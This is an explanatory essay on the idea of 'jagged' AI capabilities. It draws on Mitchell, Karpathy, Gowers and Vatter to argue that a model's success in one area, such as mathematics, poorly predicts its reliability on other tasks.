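Many researchers have stopped looking for a single level of ability and describe models' capabilities as jagged. O'Toole (2026), in *Phrase*, traces the expression "jagged intelligence" to Karpathy's post. Ethan Mollick replied to the post that a 2023 paper he had co-written on AI and office work had already used the term "jagged technological frontier" for the line separating tasks that AI does easily from seemingly similar ones that it can't do. Karpathy conceded that he might have come across the phrase.

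Melanie Mitchell develops the idea in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026). She writes that skill at one thing often predicts skill at similar things among people, but not among AI systems. One of her examples is a word problem, again from Apple researchers, in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190 whatever the size of the kiwis. Models did substantially worse on problems with such irrelevant details than on the same problems without them.

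Mitchell's statement is compatible with the strong correlations between benchmarks, because those correlations compare models with one another. Suppose one model scores 90 percent on proofs and 60 percent on reading pictures, and another scores 80 and 50. Both tests rank the models in the same order, but each model scores 30 points lower on pictures than on proofs. Someone who knew only that a model scored 90 percent on proofs would still badly overestimate how well it reads pictures.

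The description "jagged" can fit almost any result after the fact, though, so to be useful it needs an account of where the gaps will be. Bhatia's puzzle model is a simple case where such an account is possible, because it failed where its training had contained no examples. It failed even when the board was already solved and it only had to leave it unchanged. Users of commercial models can't inspect the training data in this way, so they mostly discover the gaps when the model fails.

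Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. That brings the jagged view close to the old claim about limits, but the term "jagged" doesn't imply how long a gap will last. It may last for years or disappear with the next release.

For practical decisions, the jagged view, which treats a model's abilities as uneven across tasks, is more useful than an overall verdict. The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026) applies it to employment. Most jobs consist of many tasks, so AI may take over some and leave the rest to people. An employer then needs to know the error rate for each task, and a model's trouble counting the letters in "strawberry" matters only if the job involves counting letters.

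### What sort of mathematics models do well

Even within research mathematics, models seem better at some things than others. In August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers (2026) called the results "extraordinarily impressive" in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* and tried to work out what they had in common.

Nearly all of the most famous results by models up to then were examples or counterexamples. A single object that lacks a property refutes the conjecture that every object of its kind has it. OpenAI's model had constructed the first non-sofic group, which settled one of the most important questions in group theory. Models had also proved difficult general theorems, but in Gowers's view none were yet as strong as their best counterexamples.

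Gowers doubts that models have a special talent for statements of the form "there is an object such that", because mathematicians also constantly need to find things to prove general theorems, such as a stronger statement that makes a proof by induction work. He suggests that models' success at finding such objects comes from two obvious strengths. They know an enormous amount of mathematics, and they work fast enough to make many failed attempts. Those strengths suit some ways of finding an example, such as trying all the standard objects or picking one at random and showing that it probably works.

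Other ways require a sense of whether an approach is getting anywhere, which Gowers calls a "nose". If every step of a search offers ten choices and a solution takes 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ paths, too many for any computer to check. A mathematician who can tell which two choices are promising at each step has only about a million paths left. Gowers's impression from working with GPT-5.6 Pro was that it didn't yet have this sense to the same degree as a mathematician. It would report that it had reduced his question to a narrower one, which sounded promising until it had happened five times without progress.

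Gowers gives two reasons why models may be slow to acquire it. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so they rarely show a model how their authors chose a direction. And a system that can get by with a wasteful search has little need to learn a better one. Gowers presents this as a conjecture, and he thinks it likely that models will get past the obstacle quite soon. He would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, whose method was unlike anything he had thought of trying.

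Some readers treated Gowers's post as a verdict on models' limits. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* complains that The Decoder summarised the post as top mathematicians calling language models strong calculators but poor creative thinkers. Gowers said nothing about what models would never do, and he warned that his remarks might soon be interesting mainly as a record of early August 2026.

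Gowers's observation about counterexamples soon stopped being true. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a major general theorem about every nontrivial zero of the zeta function. His idea about having a nose for which directions to pursue is harder to judge, because Alpöge guided the approach for months and may have supplied that judgement.

### The same mistake in reverse

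A model's famous proof can mislead people about its general capabilities, just as a famous miscount can. A medal in mathematics is a good sign of a person's ability in other demanding subjects, but it may not indicate the same about a model. Mitchell argues that tests for people rest on assumptions about people, for instance that nobody taking them has memorised large parts of the internet.

In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, Vatter describes two models that tied with 46 of the world's best high-school students in a mathematics competition. Like the students, the models got full or nearly full marks on five problems and almost nothing on the hardest. Yet Vatter, a mathematics professor who has used such models for years, finds that they often make mistakes in basic logic, which he doesn't see in students of that standard. The competition result was accurate, but it would have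 been wrong to infer from it that the models were humanlike mathematicians.

Answers in mathematics and code are easy to check during training, which is another reason for caution. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that Karpathy, too, uses this to explain why models improve faster in these areas than in others.

The conditions under which models succeed also matter. If Gowers is right about how models search, some of their best results came from a great many attempts, and people saw only the one that worked. A consultant's client, by contrast, gets one piece of advice, with no proof checker to reject it if it is bad.
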